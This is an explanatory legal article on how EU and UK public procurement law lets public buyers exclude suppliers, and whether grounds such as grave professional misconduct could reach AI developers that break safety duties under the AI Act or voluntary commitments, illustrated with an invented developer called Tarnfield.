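# Exclusion from public contracts in EU and UK law, and whether it could reach AI developers' safety failures

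## How public buyers in the EU and the UK exclude suppliers

Exclusion from public contracts is a public body's refusal to let a company compete for or win its business because of the company's past conduct or present condition. The European Union and the United Kingdom both have detailed rules on when a public body must exclude a supplier and when it may. Public bodies usually exclude suppliers for bribery, cartels, unpaid tax or failed contracts. Governments now also buy artificial intelligence systems, and some developers of those systems may prove careless or dishonest about safety. Whether the rules could cover such conduct is an open question. No court or public buyer appears to have used them against an AI developer for a safety failure, so any answer has to come from the statutes and from cases about other industries.

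### Who buys, and under which law

A public buyer, or "contracting authority", is a public body that buys under these rules. Under section 2 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, the main UK statute, the term covers any body that is funded mainly by public money or answers to public authorities, provided it does not operate commercially. Ministries and local councils are clear examples. Water and energy companies also count when they buy for their utility work. The Act does not cover the three intelligence agencies or the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, and this gap matters for AI. EU law similarly covers state, regional and local authorities and the bodies they finance or control.

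The rules cover contracts above a certain value. In 2024 the *Procurement Act 2023* thresholds for ordinary goods and services were £138,760 for central government and £213,477 for other authorities. The EU has its own thresholds in euros. A department that pays for a few dozen chatbot subscriptions could easily stay below the threshold.

UK law on exclusion began as EU law, in Article 57 of Directive 2014/24/EU. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own national law, and the UK, then a member, did this in the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. Separate regulations covered utilities, concessions and defence. After Brexit, Parliament combined all four sets into one Act, as isurv's *What is regulated procurement?* explains. The Act received royal assent in October 2023, and its exclusion rules took effect on 24 February 2025. They keep much of the directive's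 structure but add new grounds, cover more of a supplier's corporate group and give buyers more freedom over what evidence of reform to accept. In the EU, the 2014 directive still applies, although the European Commission proposed a replacement in September 2026.

*Procurement Act 2023*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, describes the Act as the rulebook for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. UK government departments must also follow it when they buy in Scotland. Scottish councils and other devolved Scottish authorities are mostly outside the Act and follow Scottish regulations, which are also based on the EU directive.

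### The grounds

An exclusion ground is a fact about a supplier that requires or allows a buyer to refuse it a contract. If the ground is mandatory, the buyer has to exclude. If it is discretionary, the buyer can choose. (EU texts call discretionary grounds "optional", and call a supplier an "economic operator".)

Most of the EU's mandatory grounds are convictions by final judgment for corruption, fraud, terrorism, money laundering, child labour and trafficking, or taking part in a criminal organisation. A final ruling that the supplier owes taxes or social security contributions is also a ground, until the supplier pays or agrees to pay. The UK's longer list, in Schedule 6 to the Act, adds corporate manslaughter, theft, blackmail and a range of labour and tax offences. It also includes several grounds that need no conviction, such as a finding by the competition regulator that the supplier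 took part in a cartel.

Neither list mentions AI, or product safety in general. A developer could still fall under the mandatory grounds if it were convicted of an ordinary crime, such as fraud for lying about a product or, in the UK, corporate manslaughter if gross mismanagement led to a death. Otherwise, exclusion over AI safety will almost always have to rest on a discretionary ground.

Article 57 has nine optional grounds for exclusion, including grave professional misconduct, serious or persistent failings in an earlier public contract, and serious misrepresentation to the buyer. The UK equivalents in Schedule 7 to the Act include professional misconduct, breach of contract, poor performance and improper behaviour in a procurement, with a separate ground for threats to national security. An EU member state may make an optional ground compulsory for all its buyers, whereas in the UK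 the decision stays with the individual buyer. The Welsh Government's guidance for public bodies, *Exclusions* (2026), warns them against any policy of always or never excluding suppliers on a particular ground.

### How a buyer reaches a decision

In the UK, a supplier first declares, when it bids, whether any exclusion ground applies to it or to its "connected persons", meaning people and companies tied to it by ownership, control or office. It does this through a central online platform. The buyer also checks the debarment list, a central register of suppliers that a minister has found to be a risk. If the procurement has several stages, the buyer must decide whether the supplier is excludable before letting it past the first stage, and must consider this again before assessing the final tenders. EU buyers may exclude a supplier at any time during the procedure, for acts before or during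 it.

A buyer can check the supplier's declaration against other sources. The Welsh Government encourages buyers with suspicions to look at foreign debarment lists, reports by campaign groups and independent researchers, peer-reviewed articles and the press. Much of what outsiders know about AI developers' safety practices comes from such sources. The buyer must still satisfy itself that the conduct took place, and the evidence must concern the particular supplier.

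Under section 57 of the UK's Procurement Act 2023, a supplier is an "excluded supplier" (mandatory ground) or an "excludable supplier" (discretionary ground) if the buyer thinks that a ground applies and that the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to occur again. The buyer does not have to make this judgement about a supplier already on the debarment list, because a minister has made it. Before deciding that a supplier is excluded or excludable, the buyer must give it a reasonable chance to argue its case and to show what it has changed. Lawyers call such changes "self-cleaning".

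Under EU law, a ground for exclusion is enough by itself to exclude a supplier, unless the supplier proves that it has become reliable again by compensating for the damage, cooperating with investigators and taking concrete steps to prevent a repeat (known as self-cleaning). UK law is more favourable to the supplier on paper, because the buyer must also find that a repeat is likely. The difference may be small in practice, because the Welsh Government also expects the supplier to show that it has self-cleaned.

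The last consideration is proportionality. EU buyers have a general duty to act proportionately, and under Article 57 they must weigh a supplier's corrective measures against the gravity and particular circumstances of what it did. The UK exclusion provisions use the word more narrowly, to limit how much evidence a buyer may demand. UK buyers instead weigh the circumstances when they use their discretion. According to the Welsh Government, relevant factors include how serious the misconduct was, how long ago it happened, whether other suitable suppliers exist and whether the risk would arise in this contract. The price of the bid is irrelevant at this stage. The Welsh Government gives the example of a bidder for IT support whose overseas business, in another sector, harmed the environment. A buyer might reasonably let that bidder stay in the competition.

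The factor about other suppliers could matter a lot for an AI developer. If only two or three companies can do the job, a buyer has a defensible reason to let an excludable one compete.

### Time limits

Under the directive, exclusion is limited in time. Member states set the maximum period for a supplier that has not self-cleaned. It cannot exceed five years from the final conviction for crimes on the mandatory list, or three years from "the relevant event" for the optional grounds, unless a court sets a different period in its judgment.

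UK law limits how far back a buyer can look. For mandatory grounds, the buyer must ignore anything that happened more than five years before its decision. For discretionary grounds, the period starts later, when the buyer knew of the event or a reasonably well-informed buyer would have known. If a company hides misconduct for four years, the period therefore starts only when the misconduct comes to light.

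The length of the discretionary look-back is less certain than most summaries suggest. The Welsh Government says it is five years and treats a three-year rule in the Act as transitional. On this reading, buyers must disregard professional misconduct from before February 2022, three years before the Act took effect, and otherwise apply the five-year limit. *New Rules on Selection, Exclusion and Debarment* (2024), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, took the same view.

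The Act's wording differs from the guidance. For professional misconduct, breach of contract, improper behaviour in a procurement and some other grounds, paragraph 15 of Schedule 7 limits the buyer to a "three-year period ending with the date on which the determination is made". That period moves forward with every new decision. In the transitional rule for mandatory grounds, in Schedule 6, the three years instead end "with the coming into force of this Schedule", so the drafters evidently knew how to write a transitional rule. They may have made a mistake in Schedule 7, and the guidance may reflect what ministers intended. The *Procurement Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* do not settle the question. But a court would start from the words of the Act, and on those words three years looks like the better answer.

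If a developer's professional misconduct became public in March 2026, buyers could rely on it until March 2031 under the guidance, but only until March 2029 under the statute. A ruling by a court or regulator counts as a separate event, so a finding in 2028 about the same conduct would seem to start a new period.

Buyers can look back a full five years for poor performance that a supplier failed to correct and for threats to national security, but under these two grounds they must ignore events from before 24 February 2025.

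| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Article 57 of Directive 2014/24/EU, through each member state's own law | *Procurement Act 2023*, mainly sections 26–30 and 57–66 and Schedules 6 and 7 |
| Who decides | The public buyer; a member state can make optional grounds compulsory | The public buyer, or a minister for the debarment list |
| Standard of proof | Mandatory: a final judgment or, for tax, a final decision. Grave professional misconduct: the buyer must demonstrate it "by appropriate means" | Mandatory: usually a conviction or an official decision. Professional misconduct: the buyer "considers" that it took place, or an authority has ruled so |
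| Maximum length | Five years from final conviction; three years from the event for optional grounds | Five-year look-back for mandatory grounds. Discretionary: five years at most, but three for professional misconduct and breach of contract on the Act's wording |
| Central list | None under the directive. The Early Detection and Exclusion System (EDES) covers only money from the EU's own budget | The debarment list |

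### Risk, not punishment

Exclusion is time-limited and leaves room for self-cleaning because its purpose is to manage risk. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance Exclusions* says the regime is not a punishment. The Welsh Government's version adds that deterrence is not the aim either, and calls exclusion "a purely risk-based approach". The risks it lists are that a supplier will fail to deliver, distort competition, damage public confidence, cost the taxpayer more, or endanger the public, the environment, national security or employees' rights. AI safety fits most obviously under danger to the public.

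Guidance is not law, but the Act supports the same conclusion. A buyer that sees no likelihood of a repeat cannot treat the supplier as excludable, whatever the supplier did. Under the directive, a supplier that proves it has regained its "reliability" must be free to compete.

Exclusion is poorly suited to punishing careless AI developers because it depends on whether a supplier can be trusted in future, whereas a fine can be scaled to the harm already done. A developer whose model caused serious damage has a good argument for being let back in the next year if it has since replaced its safety managers, paid the victims and opened its testing to outside auditors. Another developer with a smaller lapse may stay excludable until the legal time limit expires if it has made no such repairs. A buyer that gave "teaching the industry a lesson" as its reason would also give the developer its best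 argument for challenging the decision. Losing government customers still hurts companies, and they may behave better to avoid it. The law tolerates that side effect, but a buyer cannot make it the reason for excluding a supplier.

### Five kinds of AI safety failure

People use "AI safety failure" for events with little in common legally. Five kinds need separating, because an exclusion ground that covers one may not cover another. The examples involve an invented developer, Tarnfield.

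1. Breaking a binding AI law. A statute obliges developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within a fixed time. Tarnfield learns that its model helped a user break into a hospital's network, and reports nothing.
2. Breaking its own safety framework or a code it has signed. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Tarnfield's framework promises tests for help with biological weapons before every release. To beat a competitor to market, it releases a model without them.
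3. Misstating safety testing. Tarnfield publishes a report stating that outside experts tested the model for six weeks. They had it for four days.
4. Failing safety terms in a public contract. Tarnfield agrees to keep a human reviewer over every benefit decision that its system drafts for a city council. It quietly drops the reviewers to save money.
5. An accident that breaks no rule. Tarnfield does all the testing that the law, its framework and its contracts require. Its model still gives dangerous medical advice in a situation that nobody had foreseen, and a patient comes to harm.

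Real cases will often involve more than one of these. If Tarnfield skips the weapons tests and then tells a ministry that it ran them, it has both broken its framework and misstated its testing. A buyer may find it much easier to act on the false statement than on the missing tests.

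## AI safety duties, and whether breaking them is itself a ground

The EU has imposed AI safety duties by statute, backed by fines, while the UK has promises that companies made at a summit and in agreements with the government. This difference matters less for procurement because neither regime currently treats the breach of an AI safety duty as a ground for exclusion in its own right. The Commission's proposal of September 2026 might change that for the EU, depending largely on how a court would read one paragraph of it.

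### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers companies that build general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms put into their own products.

The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level.

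Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must do four things:

- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it in tests to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that it poses in the EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

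Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. Anyone who learns that Tarnfield kept quiet about the hospital break-in can see the breach. Judging whether Tarnfield tested its model well enough takes specialist knowledge, and two competent specialists could disagree. A city council's procurement team is unlikely to be able to judge that alone.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns the broad duties into steps. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security agrees to write and follow a safety framework. It must assess four kinds of risk in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must report to the AI Office on each model before release. It must also report incidents by set deadlines, which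 range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and breaking it is not automatically a breach of the Act. But a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. If it stops following the Code, it has to show compliance some other way, as Meta must from the start. A signatory that breaks its own safety framework may therefore also be breaking the law. Tarnfield's skipped weapons tests would break its framework, and they would also breach Article 55 if Tarnfield could not show that it had adequately assessed the same risk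 another way.

### Enforcement and fines

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

The Commission can also fine a developer under Article 101, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tarnfield turned over €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million. If it turned over €300 million, 3% would be only €9 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the duties themselves, and also for giving it misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order.

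No fine on a model developer appears to be on record as of early December 2026, which is unsurprising because the Commission's power to impose one began only in August. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel or change it. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Buyers who wait for an official finding may therefore wait years.

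The Commission proposed loosening the AI Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main delay it proposed was to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It did not propose postponing Article 55 or the power to fine model developers.

### The UK's voluntary commitments

The UK still appears to have no statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, although the Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies that build them. Other laws, such as those on data protection and online safety, do apply to developers, but they were not written to address weapons tests or loss of control.

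The main substitute is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models with the developers' agreement. In 2025 ministers signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that include work on safety, but these are statements of intent.

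No regulator enforces the Seoul promises, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty. If Tarnfield had made them, skipping the weapons tests would have meant breaking its word to the UK and South Korean governments, but not breaking any British law.

Schedule 7 to the Procurement Act 2023, which lists the UK's discretionary exclusion grounds, has no general ground for breaking the law. It has separate grounds for certain breaches of labour, environmental and competition law, each with its own conditions. The environmental ground, for instance, requires a conviction. If Parliament passed an AI statute, breaching it would therefore be a ground in itself only if the statute also amended Schedule 7. Otherwise, buyers would have to treat the breach as professional misconduct.

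### Environmental, social and labour law

EU law has something closer to a general ground. Article 57(4)(a) of Directive 2014/24/EU lets a buyer exclude a supplier if it can show "by any appropriate means" that the supplier broke certain legal obligations. The buyer does not need a conviction, and it does not have to show that the breach was grave or that it casts doubt on the supplier's integrity, as it must for grave professional misconduct. A buyer would therefore much prefer this ground if it were available.

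It is difficult to say which obligations count. Article 57(4)(a) refers to Article 18(2), which covers obligations in "environmental, social and labour law" set by EU legislation, national legislation, collective agreements or the treaties listed in Annex X. The Annex lists eight International Labour Organization conventions, on matters such as forced labour, child labour and the right to join a union. It also lists treaties on the ozone layer, hazardous waste, long-lasting pollutants and trade in dangerous chemicals.

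The AI Act falls outside this ground because of its subject. The EU passed it mainly under its power to harmonise the internal market, and its Article 55 deals with the testing and security of a product, which nobody would ordinarily call environmental or labour law. The Act's absence from Annex X is not the reason, since the Annex lists only treaties. An EU regulation on water pollution, for example, counts without appearing there.

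"Social law" is the vaguest of the three terms, but in procurement it roughly means the rules on employment conditions, social protection and equal access to work. In *Tim* (C-395/18), decided in 2020, the Court of Justice considered a subcontractor that had not complied with Italian rules on employing disabled people. A buyer might argue that Article 55 is also social law because it protects society, but that reading would cover road traffic law too, and would leave little reason to name the environment and labour separately.

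A few parts of the AI Act fit this ground better. Employers must tell workers' representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace, and the Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions. A buyer could plausibly call both labour law. Developers of general-purpose models must also document how much energy a model consumes, which is loosely an environmental duty. But the ground still doesn't cover the duties that matter most for severe risks. Tarnfield could lose a contract under it for running diesel generators at its data centre without a permit, but not for releasing a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

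A member state probably could not close the gap by adding the AI Act to its own list of grounds. In *Michaniki* (C-213/07), a 2008 case on an earlier directive, the Court held that the EU's list of grounds relating to a supplier's professional qualities was complete, and that member states could add others only to protect equal treatment and transparency in the procedure. A rule excluding suppliers that test their models badly is about professional quality, so it would conflict with that ruling.

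### Laws that carry their own exclusion

Some EU laws make exclusion from public contracts a penalty for breaking them, separately from the procurement directive. The Deforestation Regulation of 2023 restricts trade in goods such as soy, cocoa and timber from recently cleared land. Member states must provide for penalties that include a ban of up to twelve months from public contracts and public funding. The directive on environmental crime allows courts to exclude convicted companies from public tenders, and a proposed directive on companies' green claims contained a similar ban.

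In their podcast episode *#36 New Exclusion Grounds in EU Public Procurement and Reading Recommendations*, the procurement scholars Andhov and Janssen (2024) pointed out that these laws, unlike the ordinary grounds, treat a ban as punishment. An enforcement agency can also make the decision instead of the buyer, who then only finds out about the ban. Janssen admitted he was still puzzled about how the two systems fit together.

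Moving the decision to the AI Office would give it to a body with the technical staff and legal power to test a model, which a buyer of office software lacks. If the AI Office could add a twelve-month ban to a fine, no council would have to judge Tarnfield's weapons tests. But a ban imposed as a penalty does not depend on whether the company has since fixed the problem, and it would affect every public body at once, including those with no good alternative supplier. Under the directive, member states may let buyers set aside the mandatory grounds for pressing reasons such as public health. Janssen gave the example of a pandemic in which every maker of ventilators had broken competition law. It is unclear whether that exception would apply to a ban under a different law.

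The AI Act does not list exclusion from public contracts as a penalty. Article 101, which covers developers of general-purpose models, provides only for fines. Article 99, which covers other breaches, lets member states set penalties that may include "non-monetary measures", and a national parliament might argue that a procurement ban is one. But that argument would not cover breaches of the duties in Article 55, because Article 99 does not apply to them.

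The EU very likely left exclusion from public contracts out of the AI Act's penalties deliberately. The European Parliament and the Council adopted both the AI Act and the Ecodesign Regulation, which sets environmental standards for products, and both laws are dated 13 June 2024. The Ecodesign Regulation requires member states to make time-limited exclusion from public contracts available as a penalty. A court would therefore find it hard to read the same penalty into the AI Act.

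An AI Act fine may still help a buyer to prove grave professional misconduct. That is a different ground with its own requirements.

### The 2026 proposal

Scattered exclusion rules are hard for buyers to find. Andhov complained that a buyer would have to know which sectors had their own laws and then search for them. The Commission now wants to gather the rules together, and on 9 September 2026 it adopted a proposal for a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the 2014 directive and two others. The regulation would apply directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it.

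A draft had leaked in July. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to that draft counted exclusion grounds in eleven laws and proposed to merge them. The table below shows the draft's main changes to exclusion.

| | Directive now in force | Leaked draft of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory criminal grounds | Six | Twelve (Article 27) |
| Grave professional misconduct | Optional ground | Still an optional ground (Article 28) |
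| Breach of other laws | Environmental, social and labour law | "Relevant Union legislation", as referred to in Article 2(4) |
| Security | No separate ground | A new optional ground for suppliers whose reliability on security is in doubt |
| Self-cleaning | Open for criminal and optional grounds | Open for optional grounds only |
| Longest exclusion on an optional ground | Three years from the event | Five years |

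The longer mandatory list would rarely matter for AI safety. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) lists the six additions as crimes concerning illegal employment of foreign nationals, the environment, EU sanctions, fraud with non-cash payments, sexual exploitation of children, and deforestation. A developer convicted of selling access to its model in breach of sanctions could be excluded, and could no longer avoid exclusion by reforming itself. But a breach of Article 55 is not a crime, and the Commission punishes it with an administrative fine.

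The optional grounds matter more. According to the leaked memorandum, the Ecodesign Regulation, the regulation on waste shipments and the directive on pay transparency would lose their separate exclusion rules. The Commission said that breaches of these laws would instead come under an existing optional ground. This is probably the breach-of-law ground, which now has wider wording. If that ground covers breaches of ecodesign standards for products such as washing machines, it might also cover breaches of product standards for AI models.

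### Whether the AI Act would count under Article 2(4)

The answer depends on Article 2(4) of the draft, which requires buyers to take measures to ensure that suppliers carrying out public contracts comply with "applicable obligations relating to the strategic goals set out in Article 5". These obligations may come from EU law, national law, collective agreements or listed treaties. The AI Act is EU law, so Article 2(4) covers its duties if they relate to one of those goals.

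Article 5 has four aims: the EU's competitiveness (through a thriving internal market, more innovation and stronger manufacturing), its climate and environmental objectives, a fair and inclusive society, and economic security, including strategic independence.

A buyer who wanted to use the AI Act could start with the internal market, since the Act's first stated purpose is to improve how that market works. On a literal reading this is enough, but hundreds of EU laws share that purpose, from toy standards to mobile roaming charges. If all of them counted, the reference to strategic goals would exclude very few laws, and courts are reluctant to adopt a reading that leaves words without effect. The goal is also to make the EU more competitive, whereas Article 55 is meant to limit danger, and some European companies would say that it makes them less competitive.

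The idea of a fair and inclusive society better fits other parts of the AI Act, such as the rules on AI in hiring and the ban on social scoring. It could stretch to systemic risk, since the definition includes harm to fundamental rights, but it would be odd to describe a test for biological weapons as a social inclusion measure.

Economic security is the best basis for exclusion, but only for breaches of some duties. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals Tarnfield's most capable model because Tarnfield protected it poorly. The duty to secure the model plainly relates to economic security. The duty to assess whether a model helps with cyberattacks has a weaker link. The duties to test for other dangers and to report incidents have hardly any link, unless the incident itself concerned security.

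The three laws that the Commission meant to add to the ground support the same conclusion. Two are environmental and the third concerns equal pay, so the present wording could have covered all of them. Article 2(4) also still refers to a list of "environmental, social and labour law provisions", which suggests that its drafters had those three existing categories in mind and were adding to them cautiously.

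Article 2(4) may cover more than breaches committed while performing a public contract. The phrase that suggests this limit also appears in Article 18(2) of the current directive, yet the duty in *Tim* to employ disabled people was one that the company owed generally, whatever contracts it held. The narrower reading would rule out most AI safety failures, because developers usually test and release a model long before any public body buys it.

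Under the leaked wording, the AI Act as a whole would probably not count, though its cybersecurity duty might. Parliament and the Council could settle this with a short amendment that names the AI Act in Article 2(4) or adds public safety to the goals in Article 5. Either change would let buyers exclude a developer for a breach without proving that it was grave. Developers could then be excluded for small breaches, such as filing an incident report a few days late, and proportionality would be their main protection.

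### What changed in the adopted version

The Commission changed the text between July and September, so the exclusion articles may also have changed. In one example of a change, the law firm Clifford Chance noted that the leaked draft had no fixed allowance for small changes to a contract, but Loyens & Loeff, another law firm, reports that the adopted proposal has one, set at 15% of the contract's value.

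Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation, reproduces the proposal's full title, which lists the laws it would amend. The Deforestation Regulation was in the matching list in the leaked draft but is missing from the adopted title. The most likely explanation is that the Commission decided to leave that law's own twelve-month procurement ban in place, though it may still have kept deforestation crimes among the mandatory grounds for exclusion. The AI Act is on neither list, as expected, since it has no procurement penalty to move.

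The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* confirm that the adopted text brings exclusion grounds from other laws into one rulebook. They do not mention the AI Act or explain how far the breach-of-law ground extends. They say more about security risks, which buyers would have to consider from the planning stage until the end of the contract. Buyers could respond to these risks by excluding a bidder or ending the contract. The examples given are cyberattacks, espionage, foreign interference and too much reliance on suppliers from outside the EU.

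These provisions may be more useful against an unsafe developer than the breach-of-law ground. Loyens & Loeff describes the list of "security and public safety interests" as broad and open-ended, and a model that gives strangers working instructions for a nerve agent is a public safety problem on any view. However, most of the Commission's examples involve a hostile outsider or dependence on foreign suppliers, so a merely careless supplier fits less well. Excluding Tarnfield because a foreign state had stolen its model would be close to those examples, but excluding it over a rushed set of tests would be further from them.

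Clifford Chance notes that under the leaked draft, a buyer who wanted to remove a supplier during a contract would have to act proportionately and, in principle, hear the supplier first. The firm also notes that the draft required buyers to take "appropriate measures" against security risks without defining them. Cautious buyers may therefore do very little.

The plan also includes automatic checks, but these might not show fines under the AI Act. Under the leaked draft, member states would have to connect their databases to a central eligibility service by December 2030. Clifford Chance lists databases covering criminal records, tax, insolvency, professional registers and company ownership, but not AI Act fines. A buyer could therefore run a full electronic check on Tarnfield, get a clean result and not learn that the Commission had fined it the year before.

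That would make an existing habit worse. Janssen observed that many Dutch buyers tick every optional ground in their tender documents and then do not check whether any applies, which leaves competitors to complain. Rival AI developers would at least know where to look for breaches.

AI suppliers could also be excluded under a different law. The leaked memorandum lists a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and a revised Cybersecurity Act among the bills that contain, or were expected to contain, procurement rules. The cybersecurity bill would exclude suppliers that the EU regards as high-risk.

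### Timetable and objections

The proposal is not yet law and will not be for some time. *Public Procurement Act* (2026), a statement by the free software campaign group FSFE, shows that the proposal was before Parliament and the Council at the end of October 2026. FSFE wanted them to make control over software a test of Europe's technological independence, a cause that has so far had more momentum in this debate than AI safety.

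The talks should officially end in the last quarter of 2027, according to the European Parliament's legislative tracker page *Public Procurement Act* (2026). In *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, Jones Day considers adoption unlikely before late 2027. In July, Clifford Chance expected a deal between 2028 and 2030, noting that the 2014 reform took two years and three months from proposal to publication. At that speed, the new law would be published around December 2028. Buyers would start to use it around the beginning of 2031, because it would apply only two years after entering into force. Even if the official target holds, they would be unlikely to use it before the end of 2029.

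For several more years, EU buyers will have to assess AI developers under the current Article 57 and its older list of environmental, social and labour laws.

The form of the law is already in dispute. Clifford Chance reports that 17 of the 27 member states would prefer another directive, which would leave them room to adapt the rules. The firm thinks the provisions on European preference, minimum weight for quality, and security are most likely to change.

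Whether the new law is a regulation or a directive also matters for exclusion. At present, a government worried about AI could make optional grounds compulsory, and so require exclusion for grave professional misconduct. Loyens & Loeff expects a regulation to remove most of the member states' discretion. Unless the final text expressly preserves this power, a government that wanted to be stricter with AI developers than the rest of the EU would lose one of the few means it has.

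## Grave professional misconduct in EU law

Until the EU's new procurement law applies, a buyer who wants to exclude an AI developer over safety will usually have to prove grave professional misconduct. Article 57(4)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) allows exclusion if the buyer "can demonstrate by appropriate means" that a supplier "is guilty of grave professional misconduct, which renders its integrity questionable". The directive doesn't define these terms, but the Court of Justice has explained most of them in cases about postal services, insurance, school meals and railway sleepers.

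Recital 101 of the preamble gives violations of competition rules and of intellectual property rights as examples of grave professional misconduct, and groups breaches of environmental and social obligations with them. It introduces its examples with "such as", so other kinds of wrongdoing can count, but it does not mention product safety, data protection or cybersecurity. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

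### What makes misconduct "professional"

The leading case is *Forposta* (C-465/11), decided in December 2012. *Judicial interpretation of the notion of 'grave professional misconduct' in public procurement* (Mbah, 2017) sets out the facts. The Polish post office had chosen two companies to provide delivery services but cancelled the procedure on the day it was due to award the contracts. Polish law required it to exclude any company whose earlier contract with the same buyer had ended early in the past three years "owing to circumstances for which the economic operator is responsible". The rule applied if at least 5% of that contract's value remained unperformed.

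The Court of Justice held that professional misconduct covers "all wrongful conduct which has an impact on the professional credibility" of the company. It disagreed with the Polish appeals body that had heard the companies' complaint. The appeals body thought the term meant breaches of a profession's ethics, which only the relevant professional body could identify.

Without that ruling, the ground could hardly apply to AI developers, because nobody needs a licence to train a model and no disciplinary body can strike a developer off. Mbah advises buyers to ask the supplier's professional body first, such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority for an English law firm. The nearest equivalent for a developer of general-purpose models is the AI Office.

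The Court applied the same test to a breach of general business law in *Generali-Providencia Biztosító* (2014). Hungary's competition authority had fined the insurer Generali in 2006 over agreements with car dealerships, and an appeal court had upheld the decision. When the Hungarian tax authority sought bids for insurance in 2011, it excluded Generali because of the infringement. The Court held that breaking competition rules, especially where an authority had imposed a fine, was a reason for exclusion under the misconduct ground in the earlier 2004 directive. Competition law applies to every business, and the dealership agreements had no obvious link to the tax authority's contract. A developer's duty to evaluate its models is much more closely related to its professional work.

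*Generali-Providencia* is weaker authority than it looks, though. The contract was apparently too small for the directive to apply, so the Court decided the case under the EU treaties. It used the directive only to argue that if buyers could exclude a company from large contracts for such an infringement, they could also exclude it from small ones. The tax authority also had a court judgment confirming the infringement to rely on, and few buyers of AI will have one.

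### "Guilty" and "grave"

In *Forposta* the Court also held that grave misconduct normally means conduct showing "wrongful intent or negligence of a certain gravity". A company may perform a contract badly through lack of skill alone, but the Polish rule required the buyer to exclude it whether it had cheated or just planned its delivery routes poorly. The Court ruled that buyers must assess what the particular company did, so a terminated contract cannot automatically lead to exclusion for misconduct.

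Exclusion cannot follow automatically from a fine either. Blake Morgan's *ECJ provides guidance on the "grave professional misconduct" discretionary exclusion* describes a later case in which an Italian authority withdrew an award after discovering that the competition regulator had fined the winner for an agreement meant to influence another tender. The Court accepted that such an infringement could be grave professional misconduct, but the authority still had to assess the winner's conduct on its facts.

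The fault must also be the supplier's own, though the Court accepted in *Mantovani e Guerrato* (C-178/16) that a director's wrongdoing can count against the company. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells welcomed that judgment as a "functional approach" to buyers' discretion. Tarnfield could not avoid responsibility by blaming a head of product who ordered the early release. The case would be harder if an engineer had secretly deleted bad test results, because the buyer would have to show that Tarnfield was seriously negligent in letting one person control the results unchecked.

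Recital 101 adds that minor irregularities should lead to exclusion only in exceptional circumstances, although repeated ones can cast doubt on a supplier's reliability. A buyer would have no reason to exclude Tarnfield for filing one incident report a day late, but would have some basis for doing so if Tarnfield filed every report late for two years.

German sources set a high threshold for grave misconduct. The BayObLG (2024), Bavaria's highest court, defines it as substantial breaches of law that fundamentally call a supplier's reliability into question. A sufficiently serious breach of contract can also qualify. *Überblick über die fakultativen Ausschlussgründe nach § 124 GWB*, a guide from the legal publisher Rehm, sets a stricter test, under which the misconduct must be almost as serious as the mandatory grounds for exclusion, most of which are crimes. That test is hard to reconcile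 with *Generali-Providencia*, because the Hungarian court had noted that Generali's infringement was not even an "offence" in national law.

The Rehm guide would help a buyer of AI on one point, because it covers misconduct that could have caused considerable damage as well as misconduct that did. If Tarnfield releases a model without testing whether it helps with biological weapons, the buyer need not wait until someone has used the model to make one before citing that failure as misconduct.

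### Integrity, competence and reliability

The requirement that misconduct make a supplier's integrity questionable was not in the 2004 directive, which the Court was interpreting in *Forposta*. According to recital 101, a supplier whose integrity is questionable can be unsuitable even if it has the technical and financial capacity to do the work, so technical skill alone would not protect an AI developer from exclusion. But a developer that honestly tries to test its model and does it badly has a problem of competence, which buyers normally deal with through the technical conditions they set for bidders.

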